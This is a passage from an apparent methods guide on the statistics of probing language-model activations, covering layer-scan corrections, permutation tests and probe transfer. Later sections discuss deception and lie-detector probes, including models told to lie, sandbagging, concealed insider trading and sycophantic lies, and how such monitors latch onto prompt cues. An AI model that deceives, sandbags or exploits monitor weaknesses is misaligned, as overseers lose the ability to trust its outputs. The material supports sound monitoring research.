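The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32 = 0.0016. A probe would then need an accuracy of about 0.65 (an exact calculation gives 66 correct out of 100).

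Scores from different layers are not independent, because each layer revises the vectors from the layer before and the researcher uses the same statements at every layer. A lucky score at layer 14 therefore usually comes with a lucky score at layer 15. The table shows the effect of this correlation, assuming it is the same for every pair of layers.

| Correlation between layers | Chance of at least one p < 0.05 | Expected accuracy of the best layer | Accuracy needed for a 5% error rate |
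|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.58 |

In a real network, neighbouring layers are more strongly correlated than distant ones, so no single row applies. The Bonferroni threshold of 0.65 is safe in every row, but it becomes stricter than necessary as the correlation rises.

Researchers have good reasons to scan the layers anyway. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for social bias. On its harder dataset, the best layer always beat the last one, by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points. The best layer also differed between models and types of bias, so researchers could not have chosen it in advance. But picking the highest of a dozen noisy scores could by itself produce a gain as small as 0.9 points.

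### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. With m tests, the probability that at least one true null hypothesis gives a p-value below 0.05/m is at most m × 0.05/m = 0.05. This holds however the tests are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities.

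Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and finds at least as many effects. The researcher sorts the p-values from m tests, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Holm's method is also valid however the tests are correlated, so Bonferroni's only advantage is that a reader can apply it mentally.

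The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. The researcher sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and calls the first i results significant. The method is valid for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid for any correlation.

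Suppose a researcher has tested probes for five concepts, each at one layer that she chose in advance.

| Concept | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| Sentiment | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Tense | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Formality | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| Sarcasm | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

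Only truth is significant under Bonferroni, Holm adds sentiment, and Benjamini–Hochberg adds everything else except sarcasm. Benjamini–Hochberg gives more significant results because it allows some false positives. That suits a search through thousands of neurons for candidates to study further, or a set of results where one false positive would not change the conclusion. Martorell and Bianchi used it across their 32 combinations of model and emotional state. Holm is better when each result supports its own claim. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for facts about the spelling of a word. They found that asking a question about the word adds information to the activations, and that this effect grows with model size. They claim this for each of four tasks, and all four results remained significant after Holm's correction (p ≤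 0.018).

Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% keeps the proportion of passing results that are false to at most 5% on average over many repeats of the whole study. If none of the effects is real, every result that passes is false, and the method only ensures that at most 5% of such studies have any passing results. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, overstates this guarantee when it explains that if k results pass at a rate of 5%, no more than about 0.05k of them should be false.

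Correcting for the number of layers tested can make a significant result nonsignificant. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested whether a probe trained to detect conflicts between a text and a model's memory also worked on another kind of claim. At layer 28, the probe's AUROC of 0.665 beat two sets of random directions, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.02. After Holm's correction over 21 layers, the lowest p-values were 0.61 and 0.39. A probe trained on the new kind of claim reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96, so the activations did contain the information, but there was no good evidence that the original probe could detect it.

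### The maximum-statistic permutation test

For a scan over layers, a permutation test can account for the correlation between them automatically:

1. Train and test a probe at every layer and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffle for all layers.
3. Retrain and test the probes at every layer, and again record only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, then apply the Monte Carlo formula to the highest scores.

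The test controls the family-wise error rate. If the layers are strongly correlated, the best null score will be only a little above a typical one, so the threshold will be lower. Comparing the other layers' scores with the same null maxima also gives each a corrected p-value. Using the same shuffle for all layers is essential because separate shuffles would destroy the correlation and make the threshold too strict.

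*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies this test to a scan over 29 layers. Its statements come in pairs, one true and one false, so it swaps the labels at random within each pair. None of 200 null scans matched the real one, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same idea to compare two models. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the most similar pair may have a high similarity score even if the models have nothing in common.

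A permutation test that repeats the choice of layer can set a high threshold for significance. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether the activations of four Polish language models distinguish famous people and places from invented ones. With 42 names in each group and one layer chosen in advance, an AUROC of about 0.60 would be significant at the 5% level. When Brzezinka repeated the choice of layer in every permutation, the threshold rose to between 0.70 and 0.74. The main results were still far above it, at 0.95 or more. But when he tried to predict which questions about famous athletes a model would answer correctly, one probe scored below its own threshold, although its AUROC might have looked respectable without that comparison.

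The maximum-statistic test also needs far fewer shuffles than correcting each layer's permutation p-value separately. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a layer needs at least 639 shuffles to pass a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016. The maximum-statistic test can reach 0.05 with 19 shuffles, although a few hundred give a more stable answer.

Retraining 32 probes hundreds of times may still be slow. *Excess Separability* (2026), which detects whether a model was trained on a benchmark, avoids retraining by using ridge regression, a linear probe whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so each new shuffle of the labels takes one multiplication. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles at 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop. Its test also needs no correction across layers, because it uses a single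 summary statistic chosen in advance.

| Method | Error that it controls | Typical use in a probe study |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Any false positive | A quick check of someone else's results |
| Holm | Any false positive | A few concepts or tasks, each with its own claim |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Share of false positives among the findings | A search through many neurons or concepts |
| Maximum-statistic permutation | Any false positive | The best of many correlated layers or settings |

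### Three significant layers in a row

Some researchers try to rule out luck by requiring several neighbouring layers to pass. This would be very strict if the layers were independent. With 48 layers, the chance that three particular neighbours all pass at the 5% level would be 0.05³, and the chance of such a run anywhere at most 46 × 0.05³, or about 0.6%.

In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on a model that predicts protein structures. They shuffled the labels, used the same shuffle at all 48 layers, and counted how often a run appeared. The three-layer rule produced a false alarm in 12% to 17% of the shuffled datasets, at least 20 times the rate for independent layers. A five-layer rule lowered the rate to between 4% and 7%.

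Correlation between neighbouring layers can also make a signal appear to start at the wrong layer. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues made artificial activations with 65 stages and added a weak signal from stage 20 onwards. When neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9, the three-layer rule placed the start of the signal at stage 1. The five-layer rule placed it correctly, but the number of layers needed will depend on the network and the data. Researchers who use such a rule should therefore measure its false-alarm rate on their own data with the labels shuffled.

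### Which tests belong together

All these methods limit errors over a family, a set of tests that the researcher chooses. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. The 16 tests behind its main claims form one family. A second family contains another 24 tests, which check whether one of those claims depends on any single ingredient of its measure.

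For a probe, the family should include every option that could have ended up as the reported result. A researcher who tries 32 layers, three token positions and four penalties on large weights, then reports the best combination, has searched 384 options, even if her paper only graphs the 32 layers. If all 384 were independent and at chance, the best would have an expected accuracy of about 0.65 on 100 statements, compared with 0.60 for the best of 32. The true figure would be lower than 0.65 because changing the penalty often barely changes the probe. A maximum-statistic test can account for this overlap if she repeats the whole search after each shuffle, including the options she dropped.

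Searching over combinations quickly increases the number of tests to correct for. *TextSeal* (2026), a method for marking AI-generated text, searches a document for marked passages and corrects for every set of passages it could have selected. By the same logic, a researcher who reports the best pair of layers out of 32 would correct for all 496 possible pairs.

An unrecorded search is harder to correct for. A researcher may have tried two other concepts, a different template and a larger probe over several months, and she can't repeat those decisions in a permutation test. But if she fixes every choice beforehand and runs a single test on new statements, the result needs no correction, however long the search was.

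Correcting for multiple comparisons also doesn't change the unit of replication. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* notes that because it ran each question only once, its tests concern variation between questions, and that adjusting p-values can't change this. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) correctly reduces each seed to one observation per layer before applying Benjamini–Hochberg across the layers.

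### A significant layer can have an inflated score

A corrected p-value helps determine whether there is a signal, but it does not change the score. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.70 at all 32 layers. With 100 test statements, each observed accuracy has a standard error of 0.046, so the best of 32 independent layers should score about 0.70 + 2.07 × 0.046 = 0.795. This score easily passes the Bonferroni threshold, and the signal is real, but the reported accuracy is nearly ten percentage points too high. If the observed accuracies had a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of layers, the best would still score about 0.73. With 10,000 statements, the inflation would be at most one percentage point.

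Neuroscientists call the underlying mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), define it as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the selection can affect the result. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one such analysis, and another 14% gave too little detail to judge. The distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that all these papers' main claims were wrong.

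But it can also be extreme. In one example, they used a classifier to predict from brain activity which of two tasks a person was doing. They used all the data to select voxels that differed significantly between any two conditions, before splitting the data into training and test sets. Accuracy was above 90%, and results were equivalent when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy at predicting the task fell to chance on both the random numbers and the real data. The classifier could still tell from the real data what kind of object the person was looking at, with about 75% accuracy.

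The same thing would happen if a researcher used all her statements to pick the 50 neurons that best correlate with truth, then split the statements into separate training and test sets for a probe on those neurons. She would already have used the test statements to choose the neurons.

A second example shows that correcting the selection step doesn't help. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D. They located the region by searching for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a proper family-wise correction. When they compared A with B in the selected voxels, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected five. The search had tended to select voxels in which noise raised the response to A. Similarly, if a researcher chooses the layer where her probe does best with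 template A, a comparison of templates A and B at that layer will be biased towards A.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on data not used in the final test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers by cross-validation within its training data and takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. It then tests the probe on other datasets, so the choice of layer can't inflate the test scores. Martorell and Bianchi chose each probe's layer on 40 separate texts, so the search doesn't inflate the probes' associations with the models' ratings either.

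The data used to choose a layer must still contain enough examples of what the probe is meant to detect. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, chose layers for probes that detect unsafe actions. It warns that its validation scores don't account for this choice. For one Qwen model, the 2,560 validation responses included only two unsafe actions, both from the same family of scenarios. A probe could therefore detect only 0%, 50% or 100% of the unsafe actions, which is too coarse a scale for ranking layers.

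With a small dataset, a researcher may not be able to afford a separate validation set. Nested cross-validation uses every item for testing without letting it influence the choice of layer:

1. Split the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Within the other four, run a smaller cross-validation, for example with three folds, and pick the layer with the best average score.
3. Retrain the probe at that layer on all four folds and test it on the fold set aside.
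4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the five test scores.

With 32 layers, this takes 32 × 3 × 5 = 480 small training runs plus five final ones, which require little compute for a linear probe on stored activations. Different outer folds may select different layers, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the search, rather than how well any one layer works.

In several recent studies, this precaution changed the scores very little. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) used the five-fold and three-fold design above and found inflation of at most 0.010. Acharya and colleagues chose among 12 layers, with 800 examples per task. The highest score over layers exceeded the score with separate selection by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Brzezinka's scores fell from 0.95–1.00 to 0.93–0.99.

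These studies had strong signals or hundreds of examples, and scores near 1 have little room for inflation. Their results may not hold for a weak signal and 100 test items, where the table above suggests that choosing the layer inflates the score by 0.03 to 0.10. Researchers can check for this by reporting both scores. If the two differ by less than the standard error, the search probably didn't matter much.

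### Selecting neurons

A search over neurons is more likely to produce false positives than a search over layers because there are many more neurons. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one concept, such as Paris, as part of an audit of claims about 17 models. They measured selectivity by d′, the difference between a neuron's average responses to the concept and to other texts, divided by the standard deviation of its responses. In one representative model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to select them but only about 2 on new data. Some did worse than neurons selected for made-up concepts.

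If the responses were normally distributed, a d′ of 6 would correspond to an AUROC above 0.9999, and a d′ of 2 to an AUROC of about 0.92. A neuron with a d′ of 2 is still informative, but it no longer looks like a detector for a single concept.

Another result from the audit shows that new data can't correct every kind of selection. Wu and colleagues gave models the numbers from 1 to 40 and looked for neurons that respond to magnitude. A neuron's response might rise steadily with the number or follow a bell-shaped curve that peaks at, say, 18. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose responses changed steadily. This was inevitable, because a response that rises up to the middle of the range and then falls has a linear correlation near zero, however closely it depends on the number.

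They then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can rise and then fall, predicted their responses to numbers left out of the fit. Bell-shaped neurons now appeared in every model and made up as much as 43% of the 30 best neurons in some. The share depends on how much better the curve must fit than a straight line for a neuron to count as bell-shaped.

The neurons whose activation changed steadily with magnitude were true positives and would have passed a test on new numbers. But the linear ranking would not have justified concluding that models represent magnitude only in this way. A researcher who wants to make claims about the shape of a response therefore needs a selection rule that doesn't favor one shape over others.

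## Testing a probe on new prompts and datasets

The checks so far can show that a probe works on new statements from the same source as its training examples. But users phrase things in their own ways, and a company may train a probe on sentences about cities and then use it to check medical advice. Researchers can change a probe's input in three ways, and each tests a different claim.

| What changes | Example for a truth probe | Claim that a good score supports |
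|---|---|---|
| Items from the same source | Other cities in the same template | The probe works for this dataset and this wording |
| Wording of the same task | The same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" | The probe works for these facts however a user presents them |
| Situation | Answers to medical questions, or false claims in a role-play | The probe detects something that these situations have in common |

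A new dataset usually changes the wording, the topic and the difficulty together, so a drop in AUROC doesn't reveal its own cause.

### New wordings around the same statement

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) changed only the text around a statement. They trained some probes on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and others on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of probe had almost unrelated weights for simple facts. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on statements that followed the question.

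However, probes trained with differently worded questions had very similar weights. A researcher who trained on three such questions and tested on a fourth could wrongly conclude that wording hardly matters. She should group similar prompts into families and put each family entirely in either the training set or the test set, as she would with statements about the same fact.

*Rift* (2026) trained a lie detector for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on one subject, such as geography, and tested it on another. The AUROC was 1.0 for every pair of subjects. But every lie followed the same role-play template, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As *Rift* acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

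### Two thousand deception probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) measured how much the choice of training prompt matters for deception probes. They presented factual statements to Gemma 2 9B as its own output. Each statement appeared once after a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) asking for honesty and once after one asking for deception. They trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. In most versions, the probe's input excluded the last few tokens of each statement, which might reveal whether the statement was true.

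Researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of four factors and scored them on 150 responses from three deception datasets. They then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Factor | Values tried | Share of variance in AUROC, Gemma 2 9B | Share, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | Pairs of honest and deceptive prompts, from a pool of 57 | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 20, 25 and 31 in Gemma | 2.7% | 5.8% |
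| Training facts | 12 sets, including a control without facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 5 rules | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | | 23.6% | 18.4% |

(The last figure for Llama is the remainder after subtracting the other four.)

Analysis of variance produces these shares by comparing the average score at each value of a factor with the overall average. If every combination occurs equally often, then

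sum of squares for a factor = sum over its values of (number of scores at that value) × (their average − overall average)²

and the factor's share is this number divided by the sum of (score − overall average)² over all scores. The unexplained part contains interactions between factors, unless the analysis models them separately, and noise.

In this invented example, a researcher tries three prompts at three layers.

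| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Layer 25 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Layer 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With only layers 20 and 25, the overall average is 0.72 and the three prompts average 0.61, 0.73 and 0.82. The sum of squares for prompts is 2 × (0.11² + 0.01² + 0.10²) = 0.0444, which is 94% of the total of 0.0472. The layer accounts for 5%. If she adds layer 4, where every probe is at chance, the prompts' share falls to 21% and the layer's rises to 69%, even though the scores at layers 20 and 25 haven't changed.

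The 2.7% for layers in Gemma therefore comes from comparing only three of its 42 layers, all middle or late. Earlier layers can behave very differently. Poulis and colleagues found that at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 1 on new statements of that kind but near 0 on negated ones, because it scored false negated statements above true ones. At the middle layers, the probe ranked both kinds correctly.

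The range of prompts matters just as much. The pool of 57 pairs covers 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and seven non-deceptive control behaviours, such as joking. If the 2,000 probes included these controls, the controls' low scores would have increased the prompts' share. The training facts varied less, since nearly all were short statements.

Natarajan and colleagues also scored every probe on the same 150 responses. If a prompt happens to suit those responses, all the probes trained with it score higher, and the analysis includes this chance gain in the effect of the prompt.

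They conclude that their probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The variance shares don't establish this, because a probe that only recognised the instruction would produce the same pattern. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found evidence consistent with both explanations. In 29% to 41% of his "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. His probes detected these as well as actual lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both in the two models he checked.

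### The best average probe and the best probe for each dataset

Natarajan and colleagues next kept the layer, facts and tokens fixed and tested probes with different instruction pairs on ten deception datasets. The probe using a standard pair from earlier work had a mean AUROC of 0.689, but its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across the datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.165. If the ten datasets were a random sample of situations, the 95% interval for the mean would be about 0.57 to 0.81. Five of them come from the same benchmark, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

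Choosing the pair with the best average on the 150 validation responses raised the mean to 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the standard pair. Choosing the best pair for each dataset, from those written for specific types of deception, raised the mean to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard pair.

The first gain estimates what a user could achieve, because the test responses played no part in the choice. It is slightly favourable, since the validation responses came from three of the ten datasets. The second gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner after seeing its score on the test data. Luck therefore inflates it, just as it inflates the score of the best layer in a scan.

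The ceiling isn't all luck, though. The pair that did best on one half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. A researcher could turn the ceiling into an estimate by reporting the average gain on the halves not used to choose the pairs. The estimate would still apply only to users with labelled examples from the situation they want to monitor.

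A user without such examples might still know what type of deception to expect. To test this, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The probe matched to the type ranked among the top three on eight of the datasets, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe on 12. Knowing the type helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

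The difference between the two gains also bears on the paper's claim that deception is heterogeneous. The 70.6% figure is weak evidence for this, because some prompts could produce better probes for every kind of deception. Heterogeneity means that different prompts work best for different datasets, and the analysis of variance could not measure this interaction because it did not include the test dataset as a factor. The split-half results are better evidence, because the best prompt differed between datasets and often stayed the same across halves of the same dataset.

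### Changing one thing at a time in medical questions

Mishra and colleagues designed their study of medical probes to separate the effects of changes in style, topic and dataset. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question-answer pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, abbreviated clinical notes and casual language. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

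To test whether probes work on new specialties, they kept the textbook style, trained probes on seven specialties, such as nephrology, and tested them on eight others. For the third change, they applied the MedQA probes to two other collections of exam questions. The table gives average results for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| Change | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Specialty | 0.031 |
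| Register | 0.095 |
| Dataset: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues describe the probes as largely robust to register. This is generous, because the AUROC on textbook versions was only 0.775, which is 0.275 above chance. A drop of 0.095 removes about a third of that advantage, and a drop of 0.21 removes about three-quarters.

The comparison between register and dataset also depends on the choice of layer. For each register, the layer with the best test score was used, while the layer for the other datasets was fixed in advance. Under three rules for choosing the layer, the register drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160, so it may be larger than the drop on MMLU-medical, but it stayed below the drop on MedMCQA.

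They also tested why MedMCQA was so difficult. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the format of MedQA left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.559, compared with 0.561), so the format was not the cause. They suggest that the wrong answers in MedMCQA may be harder to distinguish from the right ones, but didn't test this directly.

Training on all four registers raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook registers by 0.061 on average and lowered it on textbook prose by at most 0.03. This suggests that much of the gap between registers came from narrow training data.

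### Lie detectors and role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models about 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. After filtering, 8,916 responses remained.

In the simplest test, all the true answers follow the assistant's system prompt and all the false ones follow a character's system prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed true and false answers after the same character's prompt.

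In three further datasets, a cue that often accompanies truth favours the false answer instead. The cues are how likely the model was to give the answer, whether a character believed it, and whether it followed an instruction. A probe that detects only truth should have an AUROC near 1, and one that detects only the cue should have an AUROC near 0. The table shows the results for nine earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

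| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer after its own prompt | 0.196 | 0.899 | 0.941 |
| Both answers after the character's prompt | 0.325 | 0.655 | 0.901 |
| Likelihood favours the false answer | 0.399 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| A character's belief favours the false answer | 0.000 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Following an instruction favours the false answer | 0.032 | 0.105 | 0.956 |

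Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on data including true answers that violated an instruction. The probe scored 1.000 on all three cue tests, which was predictable because they had designed the training data to remove these cues. Its score of 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt is more informative, because the training data did not include the characters.

A probe can pass a few cue tests and still rely on other cues. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on all three cue tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

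These scores also depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as the default assistant. If a researcher instead wanted to detect what the current character believes, a low score on the shared-prompt test could be a success.

### A procedure for testing transfer

A researcher can combine these precautions in one design.

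1. Collect several datasets and several families of prompts, such as direct questions, role-plays and instructions. Write more than one wording per family.
2. Use every prompt with every dataset where possible, and include both labels under each prompt, so that the prompt can't reveal the answer.
3. Leave out one whole family, choose the layer and train the probe on the others, and then test it on the family left out. Repeat for each family, and do the same with datasets.
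4. Report the score for every combination of training and test data, along with the spread and the worst case.

The last step produces a transfer matrix. This one comes from Kumar's experiments on Gemma 3 27B, which covered three kinds of deception.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on answers that contradict the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
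| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

The six scores for transfer between datasets average 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.22. One probe transfers fairly well and others rank the examples backwards, so a reader who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that transfer fails everywhere. The scores aren't independent, because each probe and each test set appears twice, so dividing the standard deviation by √6 would not give a valid standard error.

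Each cell also needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a "transfer floor", the score of a classifier trained only on the words of the training dataset and tested on the new one. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, this classifier had an accuracy of 0.00 on statements with "smaller", probably because the numbers that make the first kind of statement true make the second kind false. Earlier probes had accuracies of 0.07 on Llama-2-13B and 0.55 on Llama-2-70B. Both beat the floor, but random guessing would too, so a probe should have to beat both the floor and chance.

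If the claim covers prompts in general, the researcher should treat prompt families as a random factor and calculate the standard error from the number of families. Suppose the AUROCs on five held-out families are 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.65. The mean is 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the standard error is 0.11/√5 = 0.05. With only five families, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about 0.70 to 0.98.

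A company that will use the probe on one new family needs a prediction interval, which also includes the variation between families. The interval's half-width is 2.78 × 0.11 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.34, so the AUROC on the next family could be as low as 0.50. This assumes a normal distribution, which is only a rough approximation for AUROC. If the company always uses the same prompt, it can treat the prompt as fixed and test only that one.

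Training on varied prompts often helps, but it can be hard to judge by how much. Kumar added four writing styles to his training data and tested the probe on four others. At layer 34 of Gemma 3 27B, the mean AUROC on the new styles was 0.921 with the original training data and 0.983 with the extra styles, a gain of 0.062. An earlier experiment without the extra styles averaged 0.485 over all eight, but it used layer 27, so comparing against it would exaggerate the benefit.

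### An unreliable probe or a concept with several parts

A deception probe may fail to transfer for two main reasons. The model may represent deception in one consistent way, but the probe learned an easier cue from its training data. Or "deception" may cover several things that the model represents differently.

Before deciding why a probe fails on a new dataset, a researcher should train a second probe on that dataset. If the second probe also fails, the activations may not contain the property in linear form. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained to count cities in lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the first probe had missed some of the available information.

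Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, provide evidence for the first explanation. They trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 for concealed insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They then restricted the probe to a few principal components of the role-play activations, learning its weights only from role-play as before. The AUROC rose to 0.929 for insider trading and 0.832 for sandbagging.

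However, they used labelled examples from the new datasets to choose the components, so they treat these scores as upper bounds. When a language model chose the components based on descriptions of the role-play examples, the AUROCs rose to 0.881 and 0.662. So for insider trading, the role-play data contained most of the information needed to build a better probe.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) supports the second explanation. It found that truth probes often failed on other tasks and that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which it calls near-orthogonal. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. However, vectors with a similarity of 0.5 are far from unrelated, because two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

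Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to transfer, because it gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) weighted each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is partly expected, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, any probe that correlates strongly with it must also do well.

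Ying and colleagues argue that both explanations can be true. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, including logical and fictional truth, transferred well to the others. These probes did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, and Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists.

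One linear probe can cover all these cases, but the model may still represent them separately. For example, if one direction separates true from false statements about cities and another separates honest from sycophantic answers, a probe that adds the two directions could work on both datasets, as long as neither direction interferes with classification on the other dataset. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be such a combination. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, pushing activations along most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction weakened it.

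Testing on a dataset left out of joint training separates the explanations better, because a probe can't add a direction for data it wasn't trained on. Cho and colleagues tested truth probes this way. Training on three other datasets instead of one raised the AUROC on two held-out datasets by 0.23 to 0.42 in the three models for which they give details. This suggests that the datasets share a signal that training on only one of them doesn't identify. But on a dataset with a very different structure, a probe trained on one other dataset scored 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe trained on that same dataset scored 0.99.

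The different forms of a concept probably have more in common for some concepts than for others. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports strong transfer across 16 datasets. Its probe weights were similar within each benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks. How much the forms have in common may also vary between models. In Kumar's experiments, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.753 on answers that contradict the model's beliefs in Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.147 in the 27B version.

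## Repeating a probe study on other trained models

A researcher who has tested her probe on new items, prompts and datasets may still have results from only one network. She can repeat the study on other networks at several levels.

| What she changes | What stays the same | Claim that agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint within one training run | Starting weights, data order and recipe | The result doesn't depend on exactly when training stopped |
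| The fine-tuning run | The pretrained network | The result holds for this way of fine-tuning this network |
| The training seed | Architecture, data and recipe | The result holds for the training procedure |
| The size | Usually the design and much of the data | The result holds across one family |
| The family | Possibly nothing | The result isn't peculiar to one developer's models |

Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, because each continues training from the one before. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models learn to interpret ambiguous words, covers nine training seeds of Pythia-14M at 154 checkpoints each. Its 1,386 checkpoints therefore come from only nine independent runs.

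Repeating the fine-tuning can change a network's behaviour a great deal. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 100 times on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the new classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test items. But on items such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

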